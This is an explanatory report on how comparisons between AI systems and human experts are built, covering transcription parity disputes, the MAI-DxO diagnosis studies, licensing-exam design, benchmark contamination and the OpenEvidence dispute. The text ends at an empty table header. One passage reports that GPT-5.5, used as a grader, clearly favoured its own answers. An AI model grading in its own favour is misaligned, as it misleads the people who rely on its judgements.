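# Human baselines and error auditing in comparisons of AI systems with human experts

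## What a comparison between an AI system and human experts consists of

Researchers often judge an AI system by giving people the same tasks and scoring both. The people's score is the human baseline. Claims that AI matches or beats doctors, translators or transcribers nearly always rest on such a baseline, and the result depends a good deal on how researchers obtained the baseline. The comparator, which is whatever the system is compared with, can be a single expert, an expert who uses AI, a panel, or no action at all.

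A dispute about speech recognition shows how much the choice of people can matter. Both sides used a set of recorded telephone calls from 2000 with two portions: Switchboard, where strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, where friends and relatives chat. They measured word error rate, which is the number of words that a transcript inserts, drops or gets wrong, divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported that Microsoft's system had matched professional transcribers. Its word error rate was 5.8% on Switchboard and 11.0% on CallHome, compared with 5.9% and 11.3% for the professionals. To measure how professionals perform in their ordinary work, the researchers used a vendor that already transcribed Microsoft's audio every week, and added the test recordings to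 one week's audio without comment. One person at the vendor typed each transcript and a second corrected it.

Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) at IBM thought a human error rate of 5.9% looked high and ran their own measurement, reported in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*. Three transcribers with good track records studied the conventions of the reference transcripts, then spent 12 to 14 times the length of the recordings on a first pass. After a fourth, senior transcriber checked the results, the best of the three had error rates of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's own system had error rates of 5.5% and 10.3%, so Saon and colleagues concluded that machines had not reached parity.

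Even within IBM's data, whether the system beat a human on Switchboard depends on the transcriber. After checking, the three transcribers had error rates of 5.1%, 5.2% and 5.6%, and the system beat one of them. Before checking, it beat two. On CallHome it lost to all three either way. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), writing from Microsoft in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, granted that IBM had probed human ability far more thoroughly. They also pointed out that IBM had picked its best transcriber by looking at scores on the test itself, and that more transcribers, or transcribers allowed to confer, would do better. Later that year Microsoft's next system reached 5.1%, and Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, described human performance as a range that depends on effort, which seems right.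 Microsoft's human baseline suits someone deciding whether to replace an ordinary transcription service, and IBM's suits someone asking how well people can do the job at all.

In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) corrected the reference transcripts and changed the scoring rules, which lowered a later IBM system's word error rate from 4.3% to 2.3%. The best of four paid human services had an error rate of 4.33% on the corrected version. However, the IBM system had the advantage of recordings already cut into utterances, which the human services did not get.

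### The parts

A comparison has seven parts: the tasks, the humans, the conditions on each side, the answer key, the graders, the error audit, and the rule that turns scores into a verdict. For example, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) compares physicians with MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% of cases correctly, or 85.5% at its most accurate setting, while physicians averaged 20%.

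The tasks were 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, rebuilt so that the diagnostician starts with a few sentences and has to ask for everything else. Unusual or hard tasks can show a difference in performance that everyday tasks would not, or hide one that they would. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Word Error Rate* that two speech systems had error rates of 7.4% and 7.3% on English read in a quiet room, but 34.7% and 8.8% on whispered English.

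The humans were generalists from the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. A less expert or very small group makes the AI system look better or worse for reasons unrelated to the system. Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison*, pooled studies published up to June 2024. The models in those studies, which are now old, performed about as well as non-expert physicians and 15.8 percentage points worse than experts. Many studies describe the human group vaguely. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, complain that well-known language benchmarks omit the number of people tested, and cite a claim of better-than-human image classification that rested on one person. In cancer care, *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning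 algorithms to support patient-related decision-making* reports an average of 12 clinicians per model, with a range from 1 to 109.

A comparison also includes the conditions each side works under: time, tools, reference works, and how much of the case it sees. Taking away something that experts normally use lowers their score without making them less expert. The physicians who scored 20% worked from memory, according to *Microsoft's MAI‑DxO outperforms doctors on complex case sets* (Shroff, 2025). In October 2026 the journal *Science* published a later version of the work. In that version, doctors who could consult reference materials got 36.1% of the journal cases right and MAI-DxO got 83.2%, according to *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (ICT&health, 2026). The system's lead was still large, but it had gone from "four times" as accurate to "more than twice", as Fox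 Business put it in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026). Other details may also have changed between the two versions, so the reference works may not explain the whole rise in the doctors' score.

Nori and colleagues used the diagnosis printed in the journal as the answer key. If the key is mistaken, right answers are marked wrong, and whichever side agrees with the key less is at a disadvantage. When the key is one person's work, it helps to know how much a second person's answers would differ from it. In *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026), automatic transcripts differed from the human reference by 5.14%, and a second human transcriber differed from the first by 2.57%.

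The grader was another AI model, working from a rubric that physicians had written. Graders who miss subtle faults, or who see too little of the work to notice them, make real differences look smaller. The best demonstration comes from machine translation. After a Microsoft system seemed to equal professional translators from Chinese to English, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, had people judge its output again. Professional translators ranked the human version clearly above the machine's, while non-experts ranked the two so closely that the difference was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. When professionals judged accuracy from isolated sentences, they preferred the machine 49.5% of the time and the human 41.4%. When they saw whole documents from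 the same two sources, they preferred the machine 37% of the time and the human 52%.

An error audit is a planned search for mistakes, with a stated sample, reviewers and rules. If reviewers search one side harder, they will find more mistakes there. Nori and colleagues audited the test itself, not the reasoning of the doctors or the system. Physicians read 508 replies from the AI model that handed out case findings, flagged eight as potentially problematic, and decided that none had given away the diagnosis.

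The last component is the verdict rule. Changing the pass mark, or the size of gap that counts as a difference, can change the winner even when every answer stays the same. Nori and colleagues counted a diagnosis as correct if it scored at least 4 out of 5, reasoning that a doctor would then treat the patient in much the same way. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), which announced the translation result, defined parity as no statistically significant difference between human and machine scores. Under this definition, a smaller test makes parity easier to declare, because differences are harder to detect.

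### The basic measures

Suppose an AI system and a doctor read the same 200 chest X-rays, and according to the answer key, 20 of the patients have pneumonia.

| | AI system | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 18 | 14 |
| Ill patients missed | 2 | 6 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 27 | 6 |
| Healthy patients cleared | 153 | 174 |
| Accuracy | 85.5% | 94% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | 90% | 70% |
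| Specificity | 85% | 97% |
| Precision | 40% | 70% |
| Kappa, against the answer key | 0.48 | 0.67 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a reader gets right. Sensitivity, more often called recall in computer science, is the share of ill patients whom the reader flags. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom the reader clears. Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct.

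The doctor is more accurate, but the AI system has higher sensitivity. Which of them is better depends on how harmful a missed pneumonia is compared with a false alarm, which none of these percentages measures. Accuracy is the easiest to misread. A reader who cleared everybody without looking would be 90% accurate, ahead of the AI system, but would find no pneumonia. Some studies report only accuracy, a practice that *Deep Learning in Diagnosis of Dental Anomalies and Diseases* criticises in its own field.

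Precision can mislead in a different way, because it depends on how common the illness is. If the same 20 ill patients were in a group of 2,000 instead of 200, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, the AI system would still correctly flag 18 of them, but it would also flag 297 healthy patients. Its precision would drop from 40% to under 6%. A test set with an unusually large share of ill patients will therefore make the precision of any expert or AI system look better than it would be in ordinary use.

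The difference between precision and recall also appears in transcription. Faria and colleagues bought two grades of transcript from one company. The cheap "first draft" had practically the same precision as the expensive verbatim version (0.973 against 0.975), but lower recall (0.877 against 0.962). The text in the cheap transcripts was nearly always right, but a lot was missing, and the two services would look equal on a measure that ignores omissions. The cheap transcripts did not label the speakers, which made them harder to score and may explain part of the gap.

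Kappa measures agreement between two judges after subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which the two agree, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each marks a patient as ill. The AI system flags 45 patients and the answer key 20, so chance would produce 72% agreement. The actual 85.5% gives a kappa of 0.48. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the reader who clears everybody. Researchers mostly use it to check their graders. When Microsoft's own physicians regraded a sample of diagnoses, their kappa with the AI grader was 0.70 for the system's answers and 0.87 for the doctors', which is good agreement. The translation judges recruited by Läubli and colleagues had a kappa of 0.25 among experts and 0.13 among non-experts,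 so two judges often ranked the same translations differently.

A confidence interval shows how much chance in sampling could have affected a figure. The method used to compute a 95% interval would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. The AI system's sensitivity of 90% comes from only 20 ill patients, so its 20-point lead over the doctor amounts to four patients. The 95% interval runs from about 70% to 97% for the AI system and from about 48% to 85% for the doctor.

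Real studies have the same problem on a larger scale. In the data that Takita and colleagues pooled, non-expert physicians were 0.6 points more accurate than AI models, with an interval from 14.5 points behind to 15.7 points ahead. The data can't exclude a large advantage for either side, so they don't show that the two are equal, although the result would count as parity under the translation researchers' rule. For expert physicians, the interval ran from 4.4 to 27.1 points ahead, so at least the direction of the difference is fairly clear.

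### Four different claims

In September 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the investor Vinod Khosla argued in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that, for the thinking part of medicine, AI alone will probably do better than doctors alone or doctors working with AI. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, objected that some of the studies Emanuel and Khosla cited were simulations, and that most patients in other research had struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot. Emanuel answered that the essay was a forecast for four years ahead. Much of this disagreement comes from treating four claims as one: that AI scores higher on a test, that it makes fewer mistakes in practice, that it is safe to use alone, and that it improves outcomes.

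Most of the evidence is about test scores, and that evidence is strong. MAI-DxO's lead over the doctors is far too large to be due to chance. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) makes the same type of claim.

To show that an AI system makes fewer mistakes than experts in practice, researchers have to test both on ordinary cases, with their missing records and patients who forget things, and check both sides' work for errors equally thoroughly. A high test score is evidence that the system makes fewer mistakes, but not proof. Two medical AI systems, AMIE and MIRA, did well against doctors in studies published in *Nature*. According to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, the health informatics professor Julie Jacko said that many of their advantages lay in the precision and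 completeness of plans, and she saw less of a difference in clinical correctness.

A system can make fewer mistakes than a doctor and still be unsafe to use without one, if its mistakes are of a type that a doctor would spot at once and a patient would not. Safety also depends on how much harm each mistake does, which an error count leaves out. Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) makes roughly this distinction. It summarizes a *Science* study in which OpenAI's o1 model outperformed physicians, but recommends such models as a second opinion until researchers have tested them prospectively, that is, on new patients as they arrive.

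Better outcomes mean that patients live longer, recover faster or suffer less than they otherwise would. Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee this, since a better diagnosis changes nothing if the treatment stays the same or the patient never receives the treatment. A system that scores below physicians on every test might still help someone who has no doctor within reach a great deal, because the comparator for that person is no action at all.

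## How exams for clinicians and benchmarks for AI systems are built

Many of the tests on which AI systems match or beat doctors began as exams for people. MedQA, a common benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) for medical knowledge in AI, consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which most doctors must pass to practise there. Exam boards and benchmark developers face many of the same choices, but exam boards know much more about their candidates before the exam than anyone knows about an AI system.

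### A licensing exam, from blueprint to pass mark

An exam for clinicians starts with a blueprint, a plan that sets the share of questions for each area of medicine and each type of task, such as diagnosis or treatment. Without one, the exam would lean towards whatever its writers knew best.

Volunteers then write the questions, which testing specialists call items. At the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which develops the USMLE's questions, medical school teachers and practising physicians write items in their own fields, staff check the style, and a committee meets to approve every item (*Journey of an Item*, NBME, 2026). According to *Developing Test Content For the United States Medical Licensing Examination*, new writers first attend an item-writing workshop lasting several days, and separate committees review their items.

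Approved items next appear unscored in real exams so that analysts can check whether they measure what they should (NBME, 2026). The two most important statistics are difficulty and discrimination. Difficulty is the share of candidates who answer an item correctly, so a high figure means an easy item. Discrimination is how much better strong candidates do on the item than weak ones. If 85% of the strongest quarter of candidates and 45% of the weakest quarter answer correctly, the item separates them well. If the strongest candidates do worse than the weakest, the item may be ambiguous or its answer key may be wrong. The Sheriff of Sodium's *Why does the USMLE use experimental items?* (2020), a post on a medical education blog, reports that items that fail their trial usually do so because of their statistics, not faulty writing.

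The pass mark comes from a version of the Angoff method. Judges imagine a candidate who is only just competent, and estimate the chance that this person would answer each item correctly. Adding up one judge's estimates gives the score that the judge expects from the barely competent candidate, and the average across judges is the pass mark. Here is an invented example with five items:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Sum |
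|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 3.4 |
| Judge B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 3.0 |
| Judge C | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 3.5 |

The average of the three sums is 3.3 out of 5, so the pass mark is 66%. On a 200-item exam of the same difficulty, a candidate would need 132 correct answers.

USMLE judges also see how real candidates performed, according to The Sheriff of Sodium's *How is the USMLE passing score set?* (2024). An earlier post, *A peek inside the USMLE sausage factory* (2019), notes the criticism that these figures are likely to influence the judges. In the example, suppose the judges learn that most real candidates get item 4 right, and each raises the estimate for it by 0.3. The pass mark rises to 72%, although the judges' views on what a doctor needs to know haven't changed. As a check, some boards use the Hofstee method,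 in which judges state the lowest and highest failure rates and pass marks they would accept. When the two methods disagree, a committee usually weighs both, according to a student forum post, *Angoff and Hofstee methods*.

A committee makes the final decision on the pass mark. In June 2025, a committee that included practising physicians, teachers, residents and members of the public raised the pass mark for the USMLE's clinical knowledge exam from 214 to 218 on a three-digit scale (USMLE, *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2025*, 2025). Such reviews typically take place every three to four years (USMLE, 2025).

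Practical exams test skills that written questions can't, such as taking a history or calming a frightened patient. Actors are trained to play the patients, and examiners score the candidate against a marking scheme. Britain's licensing assessment has a written and a practical part. The United States dropped its practical exam during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Wikipedia's article *United States Medical Licensing Examination*.

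Researchers have given AI systems practical exams too. A comment in *Nature Medicine*, *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, summarizes a study in which Google's AMIE and 20 primary care physicians questioned patient actors in 159 scenarios. AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was right 78% of the time, compared with 66% for the physicians. However, all the consultations were by text chat, which the physicians weren't used to and which leaves out the physical examination.

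### Why a pass means less for a machine

Angoff judges imagine a candidate who has had years of supervised training and will keep working under supervision after the exam. This lets examiners test a few hundred points and infer the rest. Someone who can adjust a drug dose for a patient with failing kidneys can almost certainly also read a chart, notice that a patient has stopped making sense, and call for help. Human skills don't always occur together, which is why practical exams are needed, but they do so often enough for the inference to work.

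Trial items make the exam depend even more on this inference. An item that every candidate gets right doesn't separate candidates, so exam boards have little reason to include many questions on what all medical students can do. A machine might fail at those same things without anyone noticing. It can also score 66% in a way no human would, by getting every rare fact right and several easy judgements wrong.

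*Beyond Benchmarks* (Sun, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) notes that GPT-4, a 2023 model, passed Japan's medical licensing exam, but that language models taking the exam sometimes chose options that doctors must never choose. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models at three levels. On multiple-choice questions about guidelines, every model scored between 97.5% and 99.7%. On written scenarios that stated the clinical question, scores ranged from 29% to 66%. On real laboratory reports, where the model had to identify the problem itself, they ranged from 18% to 45%.

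These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the format and scoring also changed between levels. The models lost some points for not naming a supporting source, which a good doctor might also fail to do. But they also earned only 16% of the available points for their recommendations on the laboratory reports, and a near-perfect score on guideline questions gave no indication of this. Exam results are still informative for a machine, since a system that fails probably lacks knowledge it needs, but a pass doesn't support the further inferences that it supports for a medical graduate.

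### Where benchmarks get their cases and their answers

A benchmark's developers can take cases from exams, published case reports, patient records, or the questions that clinicians type into AI tools. This choice largely determines what the benchmark covers, as a blueprint does for an exam. The three benchmarks described in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* differ widely in design.

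SCT-Bench contains 750 script concordance questions from ten international collections. Each question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adds a new piece of information. The test-taker judges how much the new information raises or lowers the likelihood that the diagnosis or treatment is right. The answer key is the spread of answers from a panel of experts, so there is no single correct answer. In the usual scoring method, an answer's score is the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. If six experts out of ten chose "somewhat more likely", three "much more likely" and one "no change", these answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17 points. This method suits medicine, where good doctors often disagree, but it rewards agreement with the panel even when the panel is wrong.

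CPC-Bench draws on 7,102 clinicopathological conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the same series of difficult cases that Microsoft used to test MAI-DxO. In these conferences a doctor reasons through a case before learning the diagnosis. The benchmark has ten tasks, including listing possible diagnoses, choosing the next test and interpreting images. The answers are unusually well established, but editors chose instructive cases and included enough clues to solve them.

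PhysicianBench is closest to daily work. Its 100 tasks come from real requests that primary care doctors sent to specialists, and the AI system must complete them in a simulated electronic records system. A task takes 27 actions on average, and 670 checkpoints test whether the system found the right data, reasoned correctly, placed the right orders and documented them. The tradeoff for this realism is a small sample. If a system completed half of the tasks, the 95% interval for its success rate would run from about 40% to 60%.

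Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade. For longer answers, developers mostly use rubrics, lists of points that a good answer should contain or avoid. Physicians wrote the 6,411 criteria in the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues and linked each medical claim to a passage in a source, so that anyone can check why an answer lost a point. An AI model graded the answers. On 1,296 judgements, its agreement with the majority of three physicians (a kappa of 0.86) was slightly higher than a single physician's agreement with the others (0.81). Its agreement was lower (0.70) on whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly to the patient, which was also where physicians disagreed most.

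Rubrics tend to reward length, since a longer answer has more chances to mention each point. When Zhao and colleagues asked two models for concise, default and detailed answers to the same questions, the longer answers scored higher. Unless researchers correct for length, a doctor who writes a good short answer will therefore tend to score lower than a system that writes a much longer one.

Benchmarks differ from exams most in their risk of contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test questions, and often the answers, during training. Medical students study old questions too, but exam boards keep current questions confidential and replace them. Public benchmarks stay online for years with their answers. A contaminated model can score far above its real ability, and this can't be detected from the score. One remedy is to keep questions private, as with 14 of MedHELM's 37 datasets.

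### Comparing people and machines item by item

Two test-takers with the same total score may have got quite different items right. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods that many exam boards use, models the answer to each item separately. In a common version, the probability P of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>)

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% for an item with a discrimination of 1 and 88% for an item with a discrimination of 2. Unlike the simple share of correct answers, b is on the same scale as ability, so examiners can compare candidates who took different versions of a test.

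The formula can also be used to check whether an item measures the same thing in two groups. An item shows differential item functioning when equally able members of the two groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Exam boards use this check to find items that are unfair to some candidates, for example because of how the items are worded. Suppose a doctor and an AI system both have an ability of 0, and an item's discrimination is 1. If the item has a difficulty of 1 for doctors and −2 for AI systems, the doctor has a 27% chance of answering correctly and the AI system has an 88% chance. Perhaps the item depends on an obscure fact that appears many times in any model's training data.

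Applying this check to doctors and AI systems would be useful but difficult. The check requires some items that are known to work the same way in both groups, because otherwise nobody can establish that a doctor and a system have equal ability. It also misses contamination that affects every item equally, because that looks like high ability. Reliable estimates require hundreds of test-takers, but frontier models are few and often closely related.

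Sun and colleagues recommend item response theory for improving benchmarks, but their main proposal is that researchers test constructs instead of relying on total scores. Constructs are underlying abilities or traits, such as reasoning or empathy, that explain performance on many tasks. In an earlier study they cite, three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) accounted for 82% of the variation in language models' performance on 27 tasks. If researchers knew a system's level on each construct, they could predict how it would do on a task that no benchmark covers, and hospitals could reserve human review for borderline cases.

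Sun and colleagues also warn that constructs developed for people may not fit AI systems, and that using human tests unchanged risks treating the systems as if they were human. The warning applies to one of their own examples, the scoring of AMIE's conversations with criteria drawn partly from Britain's practical exam. A doctor who responds well to an actor's distress will probably notice distress on the ward too, but a chatbot that produces the same words might not. The study of 27 tasks avoided this problem by starting from the models' own results, but factors found in one generation of models may not hold for the next. The proposal's criticism of total scores seems right, but predicting success or failure on individual patients would need much finer measurements than three broad factors.

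### The dispute over OpenEvidence

A 2026 comparison of AI systems with each other showed how much the choice of questions and graders can matter. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are tools for clinicians that base their answers on medical literature. On 12 June, Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health reported in *Nature Medicine* that both did worse than general-purpose models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. On 500 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On 500 conversations from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, OpenAI's GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%.

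The first version of the study had only these two tests. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer called the design circular because OpenAI had made the model that graded the answers and one of the top-scoring systems, as well as HealthBench. The researchers replaced the grader with a panel of three models from different companies. They also added a private test of 100 questions that NYU clinicians had asked the hospital's own version of GPT. Twelve physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. The general models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62, OpenEvidence 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17. The physicians often gave the same answer different scores, usually one point apart, but all twelve ranked the general models above the clinical tools.

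Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026) reports that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. The company alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked to use its system to power a competing product and that it had refused. Oermann replied that the researchers had disclosed their relevant interests and stood by the results. OpenEvidence also argued that HealthBench rewards arbitrary matters of style. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* quotes an example in which an answer scored 20% worse because it lacked a particular email header.

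The company's main scientific objection was contamination. Daniel Nadler, its chief executive, said that the general models had been trained on the test questions and answers, and that OpenEvidence had chosen not to train on them. The reviewers had also raised this objection, and it is a good reason to give the MedQA results little weight, but it can't explain the results on the private questions, which had never been public. The company's own record also makes the objection less persuasive. In 2025 it had advertised a perfect score on the USMLE, as Kucharski notes, and in September 2026 its new Darwin model became the first to score 100% on MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*).

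Three days after the NYU study came out, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison, according to *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026). The resulting paper, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), reached the opposite conclusion. In it, 149 physicians, each working in their own specialty, compared pairs of anonymous answers to 620 questions from OpenEvidence's users. They preferred OpenEvidence's answers on all five measures, and on accuracy its wins exceeded its losses by 25 percentage points. None of the researchers works for OpenEvidence, but the company supplied the questions and ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation.

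Each side did best on questions from its own type of user. People may well ask a general chatbot different questions from those they ask a clinical reference tool, and Oermann told Palmer that the NYU questions were short while OpenEvidence's were far longer. But the difference in questions can't fully explain the results, because Feng and colleagues also used 187 questions from HealthBench. On these, physicians again preferred OpenEvidence for accuracy, by 14 points, although it had been far behind on HealthBench when AI models graded the answers against rubrics. The comparison is rough, because the systems were newer versions and the sample of questions was different, but it suggests that the method of grading strongly affects the results.

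Feng and colleagues tested AI graders by having three general models judge the same pairs of answers. The models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but much less about how the others ranked, and GPT-5.5 clearly favored its own answers. The rankings from a jury of all three models had almost no correlation with the physicians' (−0.07 on average), which supports the NYU reviewer's worry about using models as judges. Palmer reports that the clinical tools also came out ahead in July on NOHARM, a test of harmful advice.

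Outsiders can't easily work out why the two studies disagree, because the NYU group has published only sample questions from its private test. Feng and colleagues released all of theirs, which lets anyone check the results but also lets future models train on the questions.

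## Which humans are compared, and under what conditions

Both OpenEvidence studies compared AI systems with each other, so the dispute was mostly about the questions and graders. Researchers who compare AI systems with people must also decide which people to test, how to summarize their scores and what help to allow them.

### Comparators and the questions they answer

A hospital considering buying an AI system and a patient living far from any specialist may both ask whether the system is better than a doctor, but they mean different doctors.

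| Comparator | Question that it answers |
|---|---|
| Average expert | Would the work get better or worse if the system did it instead of a typical practitioner? |
| Best expert | Can anyone still do this better than the system? |
| Reasonably available expert | Would this patient do better with the system than with the person they would otherwise see? |
| Generalist | Is the system useful at first contact, before anyone knows what type of illness it is? |
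| Specialist | Could the system replace a referral? |
| Panel | Does the system match what a good institution can do with its hardest cases? |
| Expert using AI | Does the expert still add anything to the system's work, or make it worse? |

Researchers who compare a system with the average expert still have to decide whose average to take. Doctors who volunteer for a study may be keener or less busy than their colleagues. The available expert varies even more. In a teaching hospital, this may be a professor on site. In a remote clinic, it may be a nurse, or a doctor the patient must wait three weeks to see. Whether being better than the available alternative is a good enough reason to use a system is partly a moral question, which a later section discusses.

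Specialists are hard to use as a comparator because someone has to choose the specialty. Giving a case of unexplained fever to an infectious disease specialist tells that doctor a good deal about the answer, while a specialist in another field is in effect a generalist who is out of practice. A study summarized in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* has a version of this problem. Ferber and colleagues (2026) compared an AI system with ten physicians from internal medicine, radiology and haemato-oncology (blood diseases and cancer) on 311 emergency cases covering eight diagnoses. The AI system was right in 87.8% of cases and the physicians in 78.1%. The physicians included specialists, but radiologists don't usually take an emergency patient's history or decide what to do next. A fairer test would let a generalist start the case and refer it to a specialist of their choice, which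 is also closer to how hospitals work.

A panel of three doctors could be a much stronger baseline than one doctor or a weaker one, depending on how the members combine their opinions. Suppose each doctor diagnoses 20% of a set of hard cases correctly, and their successes are independent. A panel that always recognized the right diagnosis once a member had proposed it would score 49%, because at least one member would be right in that share of cases. A panel that accepted only a diagnosis that at least two members had reached separately would score 10%. Real doctors tend to fail on the same cases, which moves both figures towards 20%.

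### How the summary statistic moves the bar

Once researchers have chosen a group of experts, they can compare the AI system with the group's average or with its best member. Suppose experts' scores on a test follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. An AI system that scores 70 would do better than 84% of the experts.

If the researchers test two experts, the expected score of the better one is

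60 + 10 / √π ≈ 65.6

This is because the higher of two scores equals their midpoint plus half the gap between them. The midpoint is 60 on average, and the gap between two randomly chosen experts is 20 / √π, or about 11.3 points, on average. For larger groups the formula is more complicated, but the expected best score keeps rising:

| Experts tested | Expected score of the best | Chance that a system scoring 70 beats them all | 95% margin around the group's average |
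|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65.6 | 71% | ±90 |
| 5 | 71.6 | 42% | ±12 |
| 10 | 75.4 | 18% | ±7 |
| 20 | 78.7 | 3% | ±5 |

The system and the population of experts are the same in every row. The researchers will probably be able to report that the system beat every expert they tested if they test two, but almost certainly not if they test twenty.

The last column shows the margin of error when each group's average is used to estimate the average of all experts. The margin is t × s / √n, where s is the standard deviation of the scores, n is the number of experts and t is a multiplier that grows as the group shrinks. For five experts, t is 2.78, so the margin is 2.78 × 10 / √5, or about 12 points. If five experts averaged 60, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 72, and the researchers couldn't be confident that a system scoring 70 was better than the average expert. So although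 a system can more easily beat the best expert in a small group, it is harder to show that it beats the average of all experts.

The person with the best score in a group on a particular test is probably good, but probably also had some luck, such as a good day or cases that suited them. Microsoft's researchers made a similar complaint about IBM ranking its transcribers by their scores on the test itself. The remedy is to pick the best expert on one set of cases and measure that person's score on another. The same applies to AI systems, since a developer who tries several configurations and reports the highest score also benefits from luck.

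### What Microsoft allowed its doctors to use

The 2025 preprint on MAI-DxO describes its human baseline in unusual detail, so readers can see how each decision affected the result. Nori and colleagues recruited 21 doctors, 17 from primary care and four hospital generalists. The doctors saw only the 56 most recent of the 304 cases, which the researchers had kept hidden from the system's developers. Both the doctors and MAI-DxO got case findings by text chat with the same AI model. The doctors had no limit on time or tests, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible during the study period. They each completed about 36 cases, spending 11.8 minutes per case, and their average accuracy was 19.9%.

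Nori and colleagues didn't allow the doctors to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. The cases are online, so they reasoned that a doctor with a search engine might have found the published answer, and that the AI-written summaries some search engines add could have given hints. The researchers wanted to measure the doctors' own ability, not the quality of the AI tools the doctors could find. They acknowledged that doctors at work are free to look things up, ask colleagues and refer difficult patients to specialists.

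MAI-DxO's headline scores came from all 304 cases and the doctors' from 56, but AI systems tended to do better on the 56, so this difference didn't favor MAI-DxO. The doctors may have stopped investigating too early, since those who spent more on tests were generally more accurate. On average, the doctors spent $2,963 per case, while OpenAI's o3 model, used without Microsoft's system around it, spent $7,850. But one setting of MAI-DxO was right 79.9% of the time at about $2,400 per case, so low spending can't explain most of the gap in accuracy.

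Familiarity with the setup may have helped the system slightly. Its designers had 248 other cases to use in working out how it should question the model that held the case findings. That model refused vague requests and made up a realistic result when a doctor or system ordered a test that the original case didn't mention. A doctor used to talking to patients and colleagues might need time to learn how to use it well.

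The best doctor was right in 41% of cases, more than twice the average. Some of that gap is probably luck. If all 21 doctors had a true accuracy of 20% and each diagnosed 36 cases, the highest score would typically be about 33%. The rest of the gap suggests real differences in skill, even among experienced generalists. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, beat even the best doctor, with 49.3% of cases right.

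*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), Microsoft's announcement, reported that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85% of cases, more than four times the average rate of experienced physicians. The 85% comes from the system's best configuration, which runs several virtual panels of doctors in parallel and has a further panel choose the final diagnosis, while the physicians worked alone. This configuration cost $7,184 per case, more than twice what the physicians spent, but it was still cheaper per correct diagnosis.

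The October 2026 version in *Science* tested doctors both ways. Besides the 36% for doctors with textbooks and online references, EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives a score of 22% for doctors without them. The article also reports results from a separate set of more typical emergency department cases. The following table gives ratios calculated from the rounded scores in both versions:

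| Comparison | System | Doctors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
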